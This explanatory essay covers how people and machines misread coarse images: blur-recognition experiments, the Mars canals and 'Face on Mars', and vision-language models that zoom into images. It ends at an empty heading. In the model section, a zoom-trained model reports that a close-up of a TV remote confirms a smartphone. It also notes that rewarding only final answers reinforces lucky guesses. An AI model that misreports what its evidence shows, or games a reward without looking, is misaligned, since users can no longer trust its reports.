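In a 1964 study by Davison, one picture showed a small black puppy on grass, nibbling a bone, with a dark shadow under its body. Viewers who took the shadow for part of the animal saw something much heavier, and guessed a bull, a hog or a grand piano. A viewer who switches from "bull" to "hog" is still making the main mistake, which is to see the shadow as part of the animal. Another picture was an aerial view of a highway interchange. Some viewers saw it as if they were facing the interchange, and took the surrounding town for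 objects in the background.

To test this account, Rohrlich and colleagues ran seven experiments. In the first, 40 students worked through notebooks containing 30 line drawings at up to five degrees of blur. The researchers blurred each drawing by replacing every pixel with the average of a square of pixels around it, with larger squares giving more blur. Each student saw six drawings in the clearest version only, six in the two clearest versions, and so on up to six in all five. They had 15 seconds to look at each page and write down a guess.

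Students seeing a drawing for the first time recognized it 26% of the time at the blurriest of five levels, and 39%, 55%, 75% and 79% of the time at successively clearer levels. With one exception, students did better at any given level if they had started with a clearer version, even though starting with a blurrier one gave them more looks. The effect was large, slightly more than one standard deviation by the researchers' calculation. The students also made errors like those in Davison's study. Many saw two suitcases as a camera, with the smaller suitcase as the lens.

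The other experiments varied the kind of picture and the timing.

| Experiment | Pictures | Time per view | Delay after a worse start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blurred | 15 seconds | Yes |
| 2 | Made of solid black blocks | 15 seconds | Yes, but smaller |
| 3 | Blurred, with other objects shown in between | 15 seconds | Yes |
| 4 | Blurred | 3 seconds | Yes |
| 5 | Fragmented | 3 seconds | Not significant |
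| 6a | Blurred | 0.1 seconds | Yes |
| 6b | Blurred, then covered by a scrambled pattern | 0.1 seconds | Not significant |

The comparison between blur and fragments supports the account best. Blur removes fine detail but keeps the broad shapes, so a viewer sees a definite whole that may be wrong. Fragments keep the fine detail in scattered squares, which give the viewer less of an overall shape to get wrong. Experiments 4 and 5 used the same procedure, and the delay was significantly larger with blur. The blocks in Experiment 2 also showed a weaker overall shape than blur did, and they produced a smaller delay.

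Rohrlich and colleagues acknowledge another possible reason for the difference. Each new fragmented image adds a few pieces to those already visible, while each sharper image changes slightly everywhere, so viewers may find fragments easier to combine. The experiment with children and adults also fits the account poorly. Cropping a drawing delayed recognition more than shrinking it did, even though cropping leaves the visible part intact and shrinking removes fine detail, much as blur does.

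The delay was not significantly smaller in Experiment 3 than in Experiment 1, even though up to seven other pictures and as much as 105 seconds separated two views of the same object. *Perceptual interference decays over short unfilled intervals* (Schulkind, 2000) found significant interference with pictures only when the gap between views was shorter than 0.3 seconds, but its pictures were fragmented, not blurred. Rohrlich and colleagues argue that blur gives viewers a stronger first organization, which survives the interruption. Dattner mentions a 1966 study by Potter that points the same way, in which interrupting a blurred picture with 20 seconds of blank screen did not measurably speed up recognition.

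But in Experiment 3, the students had to look up their last answer for each object before turning to its next picture. This kept reminding them of their wrong guesses, so the delay over 105 seconds could come from those guesses as easily as from a lasting arrangement of the parts.

Rohrlich and colleagues also looked at whether guessing did any harm. They reasoned that if naming the object caused the trouble, students who had written nothing should have done better afterwards. In Experiment 1, the probability of a correct answer was 0.44 after a wrong guess and 0.43 after no guess.

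These are conditional rates, though, so selection could affect them too. Students left more blanks at the blurrier levels, and presumably for the harder drawings, so the image after a blank would tend to be difficult as well. Success after a blank should then have been lower even if guessing did no harm, which means guessing could have done some harm even if the rates were equal. A student who wrote nothing may also have had a guess in mind.

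Two more direct tests were disappointing. In one of them, Experiment 4, the researchers put several copies of an object in some pictures, expecting viewers to group the copies wrongly and take longer to recognize them. These pictures were harder to recognize, but a blurry start caused no extra delay. Only 11% of the wrong answers on first viewing revealed a mistake about the number of objects, so the copies had probably not caused the intended errors.

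Experiments 6a and 6b tested the mechanism in the brain. Separating figure from background takes roughly 150 milliseconds and seems to depend on signals that return from later visual areas to earlier ones. A scrambled pattern shown immediately after a picture should disrupt those signals. With the pattern, the delay was no longer significant, but neither was the difference between the two experiments. Rohrlich and colleagues concede that stronger evidence would require an experiment that controls how often viewers organize the image wrongly. Their account explains the failure of feedback better than Bruner and Potter's, but it remains unproven.

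### Withholding a guess or starting afresh

If the trouble begins with a guess, an observer can avoid it by not guessing. Heuer likewise suggests that analysts suspend judgment for as long as possible while information is still coming in.

Waiting can hurt an observer who has to act early. In the first experiment by Rohrlich and colleagues, students seeing the blurriest drawings offered an answer 69% of the time and a correct answer 26% of the time, so about 38% of their answers were correct. That is poor, but it may be much better than nothing for an observer who will never get a sharper picture. An observer who can wait could assign probabilities to several candidates and act on those if necessary.

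Keeping quiet offers little protection if the first glance has already fixed which parts of the picture the viewer groups together. The viewer doesn't choose this grouping and may not know that others were possible. The remedy is to start afresh from the sharper image, but that is hard to do deliberately. In Experiment 3, looking at other pictures for more than a minute did not undo the effect of the first view, although the reminders may have been partly responsible. It is easier to show the sharp image to somebody who has never seen the blurred one. A computer program can start afresh by analysing the sharp image without its earlier answer. This option also matters for language models that build on early wrong answers.

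An observer can start afresh without losing anything when the latest image contains everything the earlier ones did, as a sharper version of the same picture does. But an early fragment or written report may contain a fact that never appears again. With these, the observer needs to drop the interpretation, keep all the evidence, and consider the evidence together as if for the first time.

Heuer's chapter cites an official review of American intelligence before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Analysts said they had often hastily compared each day's material with the previous day's, without systematically considering everything that had accumulated. Heuer recommends that agencies periodically re-examine key problems "from the ground up". He also observes that an analyst new to a country may notice something that colleagues with ten years' experience have missed.

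## Canals and a face on Mars

The blur experiments provided a sharper picture within a few minutes, but astronomers studying Mars had to wait decades for one. In the meantime, some people concluded that Martians had dug canals, and later that somebody had carved a giant face. The pictures were too coarse to support either conclusion.

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli mapped a network of fine straight lines on Mars, the "canals." Percival Lowell, an American businessman who paid for his own observatory in Flagstaff, Arizona, saw them too. According to Space.com's *Mariner 4*, he thought intelligent beings might have built them. By 1906 he regarded their existence as settled. In *First photographs of the canals of Mars*, Lowell offered photographs as objective proof and remarked that the observers had not needed any. A photograph doesn't depend on anyone's drawing, but one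 no sharper than the view through the eyepiece still leaves open whether the lines are really there.

### The Greenwich schoolboys

The British astronomer Walter Maunder had suggested in 1894 that the lines were the sum of many details too small to see separately. To test this, Evans and Maunder (1903), in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars*, asked boys at a Greenwich school to copy a disc hung at the front of a room, drawing everything they were sure they could see. The boys, mostly aged 12 to 14, knew nothing about Mars.

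For one disc, the experimenters copied a drawing by Schiaparelli but left out his canals. They added small irregular marks at random and a few winding, river-like ones. Many boys drew straight canals anyway, and how many they drew depended on where they sat.

| Distance from the disc (feet) | Drawings | Canals per drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 17 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 19 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 23 | 9 | 4.0 |
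| 25½ | 3 | 5.0 |
| 28½ | 8 | 2.6 |
| 33½ | 9 | 1.7 |
| 37½ | 11 | 1.3 |

Three drawings are too few to place the peak at 25½ feet, but the larger groups on either side show the same rise and fall. Boys at the front could just make out the separate marks, those in the middle saw them merge into lines, and most newcomers at the back saw nothing where the marks were.

Lowell had also drawn dark spots, which he called oases, where canals met. Evans and Maunder made three versions of one of his drawings. One version had the oases and only three short, faint canals, and all 20 boys drew extra canals. Another had the canals but no oases, and 10 of 11 boys drew the canals. The third had neither, only short wavy lines radiating from where the oases had been. One boy 24 feet away drew about 18 canals, and another, farther back, reproduced Lowell's whole system fairly accurately.

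The boys had never heard of the canals, so expectation can't explain why they drew them. They didn't invent the canals from nothing either, since none of the 19 boys who copied a disc showing only the planet's large dark regions drew one. Ordinary eyesight seems to join scattered marks into lines. Experience then strengthened the habit, because boys who had drawn canals from a favorable distance kept drawing them after moving to the back row.

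The boys also agreed more about the canals than about the broad features of the disc, and the best draftsmen drew the most canals. Agreement among skilled astronomers was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared, because their eyes all tended to make the same mistake.

Evans and Maunder concluded that the canals did not exist. Their experiments showed that small marks can look like lines, but this alone doesn't prove that the marks on Mars are small. They also argued that if Mars had real lines, every astronomer would see them and there would be no controversy. The eye can detect a line much narrower than the smallest visible dot, and almost every boy in the experiments saw the real lines at once. This is good evidence against the canals, but a boy looking at a steady disc in a well-lit room has an easier task than an astronomer looking through the atmospheres of Earth and Mars.

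### Many surfaces, one picture

The three versions of Lowell's drawing illustrate how coarse images lose detail. Each pixel records roughly the average brightness of the patch of ground it covers, so patches with the same average look the same. Each pattern below is nine squares wide and three high, and # marks a dark square.

```
Straight line        Zigzag               Separate spots
. . . . . . . . .    # . . . . # # . .    # # . . . . . . #
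# # # # # # # # #    . # . . # . . # .    # . . . . # . . #
. . . . . . . . .    . . # # . . . . #    . . . . # # . . #
```

Suppose each pixel of a camera covers a block three squares wide and three high. Every block in all three patterns has three dark squares out of nine, so the camera returns the same picture each time, a row of three equally gray pixels. There are 84 ways to place three dark squares in a block, so 84³, or 592,704, patterns produce this picture.

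Each of those patterns would always produce the gray row, so the row can't establish which pattern is there, and viewers choose according to the tendencies and beliefs they already have. The schoolboys readily saw lines. Lowell did too, and he also had a theory about who had made them.

Enlarging the picture doesn't help. The viewer needs a new one, fine enough to separate the patterns that matter.

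### A larger telescope and a spacecraft

The astronomer Eugène Antoniadi included canals in a chart of Mars published in 1902. In 1909 he observed the planet through the 83-centimeter refractor at Meudon, near Paris. When the air was steady, he saw irregular patches where others had drawn lines. Lowell objected that large telescopes suffer more from unsteady air. This can be true, so Antoniadi's observations did not end the argument.

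The map that the US Air Force drew in 1962 for planning the Mariner 4 mission still showed canals (Lakdawalla, *Blast from the past*, 2012). NASA authorized the mission late that year, and the spacecraft passed Mars on July 14, 1965, after a flight of seven and a half months. Its camera took images 200 pixels wide with a field of view of 1.05° (Drew Ex Machina, *Mariner 4 to Mars*, 2015). At the closest approach of 9,846 kilometers (Solar Views), that angle spans about 180 kilometers, so each pixel covered at least 0.9 kilometers of ground.

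The spacecraft returned 22 pictures. *Mariner IV Photography of Mars* (Leighton, Murray and colleagues, 1965) reported a surface dense with impact craters, some at least 120 kilometers across. The pictures covered only about 1% of the planet, so they were a weak test of whether Mars had canals anywhere, but they could test the maps, which marked canals in specific places. Mariner 4 flew over some of those places and found no canals, according to NASA's *Triumph of Mariner 4*.

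To prepare for ambiguous pictures, the Mariner team took aerial photographs of a volcanic area in the Mojave Desert, degraded them to Mariner's resolution and practiced interpreting them, according to Time's *The Moon-Faced Mars*. Comparing degraded photographs with known terrain can show which features survive the blur and which the blur creates. Officials also said before the flight that the pictures would be too coarse to detect plants or animals, according to a NASA history reproduced by Solar Views. Afterwards, cautious experts said that the best pictures neither proved nor ruled out life. The same 22 images could settle the question of canals but not the question of life, which required much finer detail.

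### Thirty-two pixels

On July 25, 1976, NASA's Viking 1 orbiter was searching the Cydonia region for a landing site for its sister craft when it photographed a hill that looked like a human face. The hill is 1.5 kilometers across, and the Sun was about 20° above the horizon, according to NASA's *Geologic 'Face on Mars' Formation*. Shadows suggested a nose and mouth. Data lost in transmission left black specks all over the picture, and some of them formed the nostrils and part of an eye.

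*The "Face on Mars"* (1995), by Malin Space Science Systems, which built the next camera to photograph the hill, lists 18 Viking images of it. Only two had a resolution better than 160 meters per pixel. The hill is 1,500 meters across, so in the other 16 images it was at most about nine pixels wide.

| Image | Meters per pixel | Pixels across the hill |
|---|---|---|
| Viking 1, July 25, 1976 | 47 | 32 |
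| Viking 1, 35 orbits later | 43 | 35 |
| Mars Global Surveyor, 1998 | 4.3 | 350 |
| Mars Global Surveyor, 2001 | about 2 | 750 |
| Mars Express, 2006 | 13.7 | 110 |
| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, 2007 | 0.3 | 5,000 |

Each pixel in the better Viking image covers the same ground as 100 pixels in the 1998 image. In the Viking image, the face's eye or mouth was a few gray squares, which many different slopes and boulder fields could have produced.

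Viking's chief scientist, Gerry Soffen, dismissed the face as a trick of light and shadow. Two computer engineers at NASA, Vincent DiPietro and Gregory Molenaar, then found the second image in the archives, as *Cydonia (Mars)* recounts. It also showed a face, although the Sun was at a different angle. This was a fair point against Soffen's explanation, since a face that depended on one exact arrangement of shadows should have disappeared. But the second image showed only that the hill's broad shape was somewhat face-like, which erosion could produce.

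Computer processing added less. In *Digital imagery analysis of unusual Martian surface features* (1988), Mark Carlotto calculated a three-dimensional shape from the shading in a single image and found that it resembled a face from many angles and under many kinds of light. He also thought fine structure in the mouth suggested teeth, according to Science Frontiers' *A New Face on Mars?* (1988). But Malin Space Science Systems points out that different shapes often fit the same shading. Any calculation from the old picture has to fill in the missing detail with assumptions, so it isn't an independent observation.

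Most planetary scientists thought the hill was natural, more because it was one of thousands of hills and ridges in that part of Mars than because of the picture itself. If one natural hill in a thousand looks like a face at this resolution, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 hills will. The resemblance is therefore about what we should expect from erosion alone.

### What the decisive look took

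Before Mars Global Surveyor launched, Michael Malin, who ran its camera, explained why getting another look would be difficult. The camera would photograph a strip only 3 kilometers wide, but pointing errors could reach 4 kilometers and errors in the predicted sideways position 7.4 kilometers (Malin, 1995, *Observations of the "Face on Mars" and similar features*). Malin called the idea of an artificial face nonsense but planned to photograph the feature anyway, partly for the public and partly because geologists were interested in the area.

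A new picture of the face had little value as a test for scientists who were already sure of the answer, but it had more value for a public that was not. Carl Pilcher of NASA took this view in *Mars Global Surveyor to Attempt Imaging of Features of Public Interest* (1998), a release from the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He said that most scientists believed everything seen on Mars was natural, but that it was appropriate to try to resolve the speculation. The spacecraft would pass over Cydonia three times in a month, with a 30–50% chance of success each time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success was 66–88%.

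The first attempt succeeded on April 5, 1998, and the image showed an eroded hill. For a fair comparison, JPL's *Mars Orbiter Camera Views the "Face on Mars"* (1998) also includes a version with the brightness inverted to imitate Viking's lighting.

The public had waited almost 22 years for another look, largely because NASA had no working camera at Mars for most of that time. It lost Mars Observer in 1993. Once Global Surveyor was in orbit, taking another picture took little effort. For the 2001 picture, the team had to roll the spacecraft by 24.8° and use one of about ten pointing opportunities a week, according to JPL's *Highest-Resolution View of "Face on Mars"*. By comparison, settling the canal question took 88 years and required a new spacecraft.

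### Believers after the picture

Believers had asked for this observation. According to Malin, they argued that high resolution should make it possible to prove the features artificial. Put that way, only a positive result would count. But if a carved eye in the new picture would have raised their confidence, a bare slope had to lower it, because their present confidence must equal the average of their possible later confidence levels, weighted by how likely each one is.

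Few of the prominent believers accepted this. Richard Hoagland, the author of a book on the face, complained that processing had removed too much data from the 1998 image. Novella (1998) replies in *About Face for Mars* that the Viking pictures had gone through similar processing and had a tenth of the resolution. Others made the more reasonable objection that thin cloud had obscured the view, which a clear image in 2001 answered. A 1999 forum post, *Planetary SETI*, described the new images as full of evidence "consistent with artificiality" and asked for pictures of another landform, the "Fort".

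The image is consistent with a monument worn down until it looks like a hill, but it is also consistent with a natural hill, so it can't support the claim that there was a monument. Anyone who argues that the monument wore down also has to drop the claim that the face has teeth.

Distrust of NASA is harder to answer. Let d be the probability that the agency would publish a picture of an ordinary hill even if it had photographed a monument. The picture favors a natural hill by a ratio of 1/d. Someone who starts out 90% sure of a monument should drop to about 8% if they set d at 0.01, but only to 88% if they set it at 0.8. The person who chooses 0.8 has updated correctly from a belief about NASA that may be badly wrong, and sharper pictures from NASA will hardly help.

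Plait (2006), in *Hoagland still wrong about "Face" on Mars*, mentions that people who didn't believe NASA wrote to the European team behind Mars Express asking for images of Cydonia. The request was sensible, since the images would come from a different source. Attempts failed for two years because of altitude, dust and haze, but the European camera photographed the hill in July 2006. ESA's *Cydonia* (2006) describes the hill as a heavily eroded natural landform, as NASA had. Plait expected that the new pictures wouldn't change believers' minds, and predicted that Hoagland would object to them too.

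## Vision models that can zoom into an image

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, usually works from a shrunken copy of the user's image. The original still contains the details that the copy lost, so the model can often get a sharper picture by zooming into the file the user has already supplied.

Models convert images into tokens, the units of input they process, and shrink images because they can handle only a limited number of tokens. Qwen3.5 uses one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, and Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ViRA* that a 45-megapixel photograph would need about 44,000. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts at most 3.8 megapixels, so a detail 50 pixels wide in that photograph would be only about 15 pixels wide in the copy the model receives.

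If the model crops the original around that detail, it can use all its tokens on a smaller area. The crop is a new observation for the model because it contains information the model has not yet received. Enlarging the shrunken copy would add no information, as with the Viking pictures. But the crop leaves out the rest of the image, so the model needs some idea of where to look.

### Containing the target and resolving it

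Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, treat zooming as sequential experimental design. The agent chooses each crop in the light of what earlier ones showed, as a scientist chooses the next experiment. If B is the token budget and A(d) is the area of crop d, the density of tokens is

ρ(d) = B / A(d)

The probability φ(d) that the model can make out the detail it needs rises with this density and levels off near 1.

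The agent has one belief about where the target is and another about what the answer is. A crop succeeds only if it contains the target and also resolves it. Since the agent doesn't know the location, it uses its belief to calculate the probability of success:

J(d) = P(target is inside d) × φ(d)

The agent can then expect to gain roughly H × J(d) bits of information about the answer, where H is its current uncertainty in bits.

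Suppose the question is which of four equally likely flags a boat is flying, so H is 2 bits. The boat is probably near the harbor entrance. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the options compare as follows.

| View | Share of the image | Boat is inside | Flag is resolved if inside | J | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Wide crop | 1/4 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
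| Medium crop | 1/16 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Narrow crop | 1/64 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The wide crop almost certainly contains the boat but probably won't show the flag. The narrow crop would show the flag clearly if it contained the boat, but it probably doesn't.

Finding no flag is also informative if the crop was sharp enough to show one. If the medium crop shows no flag, the probability that the boat is inside it drops from 0.60 to 0.12/0.52, or 0.23, and the agent should look elsewhere. If the wide crop shows no flag, the probability that the boat is inside it drops only from 0.90 to 0.88. Liu and colleagues found a similar response in a real model. When they showed it a sharp crop of an irrelevant part of an aerial image, the probability it gave to that part fell to almost zero and the probability for the true location rose.

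J measures only what a single crop could reveal about the answer, so a view that only shows where to look next scores close to zero. A wide view may locate a sign without making it readable, and a narrow view chosen at random will probably miss the sign. Together they can answer the question, even though each alone reveals almost nothing about the answer. Liu and colleagues call this an "information cliff". A Bellman equation would account for it by valuing whole sequences of crops, but there are far too many to evaluate.

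The formula also assumes that the model reads every resolved detail correctly, which turns out to be badly wrong.

### How FOVEA tests a crop

FOVEA, the method that Liu and colleagues built on this account, needs no extra training. It intercepts a model's request for a crop and prepares two alternatives, one at 0.8 times the requested size and one at 1.5 times. For each candidate, it then asks the model three times whether the crop contains enough information to answer the question. The candidate with the largest share of "yes" replies becomes the model's next view. That share stands in for J, which FOVEA can't calculate directly.

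The model's replies are a rough guide to whether a crop is useful. On 50 questions about aerial images, the model said "yes" to 63% of the crops that people had marked as containing the evidence and to 19% of irrelevant ones. A useful crop is therefore about 3.4 times as likely to get a "yes" as an irrelevant one. Three "yes" replies are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

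Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over five sets of test questions. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 73.3% from the whole image, 75.1% when it could crop and use other vision tools, and 77.7% with FOVEA. A smaller version scored 70.9%, 72.5% and 74.9% in the same three conditions.

The gains were larger on 150 questions about very large aerial images, where the main difficulty is finding the target. One version of FOVEA adjusted the crop at random over several steps. Another predicted the model's next crop and scored it.

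| Method | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own crops | 45.1% | 46,500 | 300 |
| FOVEA, three sizes | 47.6% | 301,900 | 3,100 |
| FOVEA, random adjustments | 51.4% | 359,300 | 4,000 |
| FOVEA, one crop ahead | 54.7% | 441,400 | 17,500 |

Looking one crop ahead gained 9.6 points over letting the model choose its own crops, but used more than nine times as many input tokens and 55 times as many output tokens. The model choosing its own crops was not tested with an equal token budget, so part of the gain may come from more computation.

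With crops chosen by people, the same model still answered only 68% of these questions correctly. In one such crop, four orange structures were clearly visible, but the model counted three. A smaller test of 50 questions distinguished failures to find the right region from failures to interpret it. Starting from a single proposed crop, FOVEA got 25 questions wrong, and for all 25, none of its candidates contained the right region. With nine proposals, this happened on seven questions, but accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%. In 13 of the remaining failures, the model received the right region and still answered incorrectly.

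Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's written reasoning makes it stick to an early mistake, as a first guess may have done with viewers of blurred pictures. When they deleted the reasoning but kept the same sequence of crops, accuracy fell from 66% to 48%. On these 50 questions, the reasoning therefore helped more than it hurt, perhaps because it recorded what each crop had ruled out.

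### Training a model to choose regions

FOVEA corrects a model's crops while the model is working. The alternative is to train the model to choose better crops through reinforcement learning. The model tries various actions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

*ACTIVE-o3* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two roles. In the first, the model receives a shrunken image and the name of an object, and proposes up to three rectangles to enlarge. In the second, it receives an enlarged crop of each rectangle and marks every instance of the object.

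The reward for a proposal has two parts. The first scores the rectangles on whether they follow the required format, barely overlap, each cover between 1% and 50% of the image, and include the objects that people have labeled. The second scores the marks the model then makes, based on how many are correct and how many of the objects are marked. Training on both parts worked better than training on either alone.

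For each image, the model generates eight responses. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each one with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two responses score 4 and six score 2, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The two better responses have an advantage of +1.7 and the other six have −0.6, so training makes the better ones more likely and the others less likely without anyone having to specify the ideal rectangles.

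The scores below are average precision for small objects. A perfect detector would score 100.

| Images | Whole image | Crops, before training | Crops, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, tiny objects | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Everyday scenes, crowded | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Aerial | 0.7 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 7.8 | 15.1 |

The relative improvements are large, but the trained system still misses most small objects. In a sample of 100 everyday images, its rectangles left out 37% of the targets, compared with 65% for GPT-5's.

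Reinforcement learning on whole images, without cropping, scored 5.2 on the aerial images and 9.1 on the driving images, so much of the gain comes from the crops. For large objects in crowded scenes, whole-image training scored higher than cropping, 23.4 to 20.9. This fits the bandwidth account, because large objects remain recognizable when the image is shrunk and a crop may cut them in two.

More looks can also make a model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues tested how well models outlined thin objects. The untrained model's outlines got worse as it was allowed more zooms, and after three they overlapped the true shapes by 56%. The trained model's outlines improved, reaching 86% overlap. Good's theorem doesn't cover an agent that misinterprets what it sees.

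### Where to look and when to stop

ACTIVE-o3 learns where to look but not when to stop. Zhu and colleagues begin with an objective that subtracts a penalty for each look, then replace the penalty with a fixed number of regions, set at three. The model selects all three at once, so it can't use what it sees in one region to decide whether to skip another.

A model using FOVEA can answer at any point within ten turns, but FOVEA doesn't provide a way to decide whether another crop is worthwhile. Liu and colleagues leave that to future work. Their formula includes H, the model's uncertainty about the answer, but they drop it when comparing crops because it is the same for every crop. A stopping rule would need H, because when H is close to zero, no crop can provide much more information about the answer. The rule would also need to account for the penalty for a wrong answer and the resources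 another crop would use.

Many other systems let the model decide when it has seen enough and reward it only for a correct final answer. *Starve to Perceive* (2026), for example, instructs the model to zoom if needed and answer if confident. Rewarding only the final answer can train the wrong behavior, as *Learning Where to Look* (2026) points out. Training may penalize a crop that contained the evidence because the model later reasoned badly, or reinforce a useless crop because the model guessed correctly.

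Lin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three versions of a street photograph in which a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. A model that always answers "smartphone" earns full reward on the first version without examining the image. DeepEyes, a model trained to zoom, enlarged the remote but reported that the close-up confirmed a smartphone. Given only that close-up in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote", so the crop contained enough evidence for the right answer. Lin and colleagues gave a model extra reward during training when it answered every version of a photograph correctly. It got all versions right in 63.3% of sets, compared with 59.3% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

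Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, come closest to directly training the decision to zoom in. For each crop, they compare the probability the model gives to the correct answer without the crop, with it, and with random patches of the same image in its place. They count a crop as needed if the probability is higher with it than without it, and as used if the probability is higher with it than with the random patches. Before reinforcement learning, only 10–12% of their model's crops met both criteria. In agents released by other groups, 47–84% of crops failed at least one.

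Their reward gives 1 for a correct answer, adds a bonus for crops that pass both tests, and deducts 0.05 for every other crop. With at most six crops, the deductions can't exceed 0.3, so a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. A crop that corrects the model's answer therefore raises the reward and a needless crop lowers it, which is close to scoring crops by their value of information.

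After this training, 31–36% of crops still failed, but accuracy on V\*, a test of small details in large photographs, reached 89.5%, at least six points above training on answers alone. The number of crops per question barely changed, at 1.78 against 1.84, so the model seems to have learned to choose better crops more than to request fewer. The failure rate covers only the crops a model requested, not those it should have requested but didn't.

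Researchers can also use examples to teach a model when to zoom. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), a model attempted each question four times from the whole image. Questions it got right at least three times became examples of answering immediately, and those it got right at most once became examples of zooming. Other examples show a model inspecting two or three regions before stating that it cannot determine the answer.

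An older benchmark, *ActiView* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), gives some evidence that models stop looking too early. It has 325 questions about 314 images and restricts what models can see. In one task, a model started with part of an image and had to say whether it needed more. Over this task and a zooming task, GPT-4o averaged 66.4%, while people scored 84.7%. In another version, models could move among four quarters of the image. The clues were spread over 2.64 views on average, but GPT-4o used 1.35, and none of the ten models reported used more than 2.43. These models may not have needed every quarter, however, because they also had a coarse view of the whole image.

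### ActiveVision

The largest measured gap between people and models is on ActiveVision, a benchmark that Zhang, Tao and colleagues published in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026). It has 85 items, five for each of 17 tasks that are hard to solve from a single glance or a short description. A program draws random shapes, paths or patterns, which fixes the correct answer. An image generator then redraws them as realistic scenes, for instance turning tangled curves into ropes on driftwood. Answers are scored as correct only if they match exactly.

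| Tasks | Example | Three people (average) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning (5) | Count the separate patches of grassland | 95% | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Following paths (5) | List the labels along a tangled rope | 100% | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Comparing (7) | Count the pieces of fabric that match a template | 94% | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| All 17 | | 96.1% | 10.6% | 3.5% |

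GPT-5.5 had the best score of six models, although it got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Raising its reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its correct answers from two to nine and multiplied the price per item almost a hundredfold. With no reasoning effort, it still got two right when Zhang and colleagues removed the image.

They describe a typical failure for each kind of task. In scanning, the model covers only part of the image, counting five or six of ten items and then stopping. The models did undercount, and by a larger share as the true number grew. But this doesn't prove that they covered only part of the image, because a model that looked everywhere and merged neighboring items would undercount too.

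Models that fail to follow a path have typically guessed its end from its start without tracing the route. On the three tasks that required a list of everything along the route, no model completed any list correctly in 18 test runs. Most lists went wrong within the first step or two, which shows that the models weren't tracing the path, though not necessarily that they guessed its end.

When models make comparisons, they rely on what they expect to see instead of measuring. The clearest evidence comes from two tasks that ask which panels differ. At medium effort and above, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and raised no false alarms, as if it had assumed that everything matched.

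The models received each image once and could not crop it, so they could return to the tokens they already had but not get new ones. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether a model failed to look again or its tokens lacked the necessary detail.

Zhang and colleagues also tested coding agents, which could crop the images and write their own vision programs. Claude Code running Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%, and Claude Code running Opus 4.8 solved 24.7%. They took 12 to 15 minutes per item, while people took about half a minute. Code helped most with comparisons, which a program can often make by measuring. Paths remained difficult. The agents solved 10, 1 and 3 of the 25 path items, respectively, and none correctly counted a set of tangled loops.

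Their programs often misread the realistic textures. One task was to count the areas enclosed by a network of strands. For a connected network, this equals the number of links minus junctions, plus one. The network had 77 links and 68 junctions, so the correct answer was 10. Codex's program applied the formula correctly but found only 67 links and 56 junctions among the cobblestones, so it answered 12. In a maze, another agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor. The agent had drawn the resulting route over the picture, where the mistake was visible, but accepted the route anyway.

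With only five items per task, a model that scores zero could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, so scores on individual tasks mean little. The order of the models is also uncertain, because it rests on counts as small as nine and three correct answers. But the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

Redrawing the images could have joined two loops or broken a path, making the official answer wrong. Human scores suggest this rarely happened. However, the scenes are artificial, and results on them may not predict how well a model reads an X-ray or a satellite photograph.

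ActiveVision doesn't test the stopping decision directly either, because it records only the model's final answer, not whether the model thought it had seen enough or whether another look would have helped. An undercount could come from stopping too soon or from inspecting the image poorly.

GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 do not appear to have public ActiveVision scores yet, so the 10.6% may understate what the best models can now do. As a small piece of newer evidence, Lin and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Claude Haiku 5.5, with a zoom tool and its highest level of reasoning, still identified the TV remote in the street photograph as a smartphone.

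## Asking for a better view: ProactiveBench

Zooming helps only when the file already contains the missing detail. If a box hides an object, no crop of the photograph will reveal it, and the question can't be settled until somebody moves the box. A vision-language model can't do that, but it can ask the user to. *Right this way* (2024) tested whether models could guide visually impaired people to a better photograph, using one kind of request and one exchange per question. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to seven situations and showed the model the result of its request.

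ProactiveBench uses existing image collections that contain better and worse views of the same thing, or from which such views can be made. This lets a program play the user and respond to a request with the next picture.

| Situation | First image | Request that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden object | Blocks or cardboard completely cover an object | Move the blocks left or right |
| Blocked video | Somebody passes in front of the camera | Rewind, or wait |
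| Poor viewpoint | A product's distinguishing features face away | Rotate the product or move the camera |
| Degraded photograph | Heavy blur, noise or other damage | The matching repair, such as deblurring |
| Unfinished sketch | The first stroke of a drawing | Add more detail |
| Video too early | The opening of a tutorial | Wait for the object or action to appear |
| Cropped scene | Part of an object | Move the camera or step back |

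The degraded photographs are the least realistic of these. A model that correctly asks for deblurring receives a less damaged copy of the original. A user with only the blurred file could not supply that copy and would have to take another photograph.

### One hidden object, step by step

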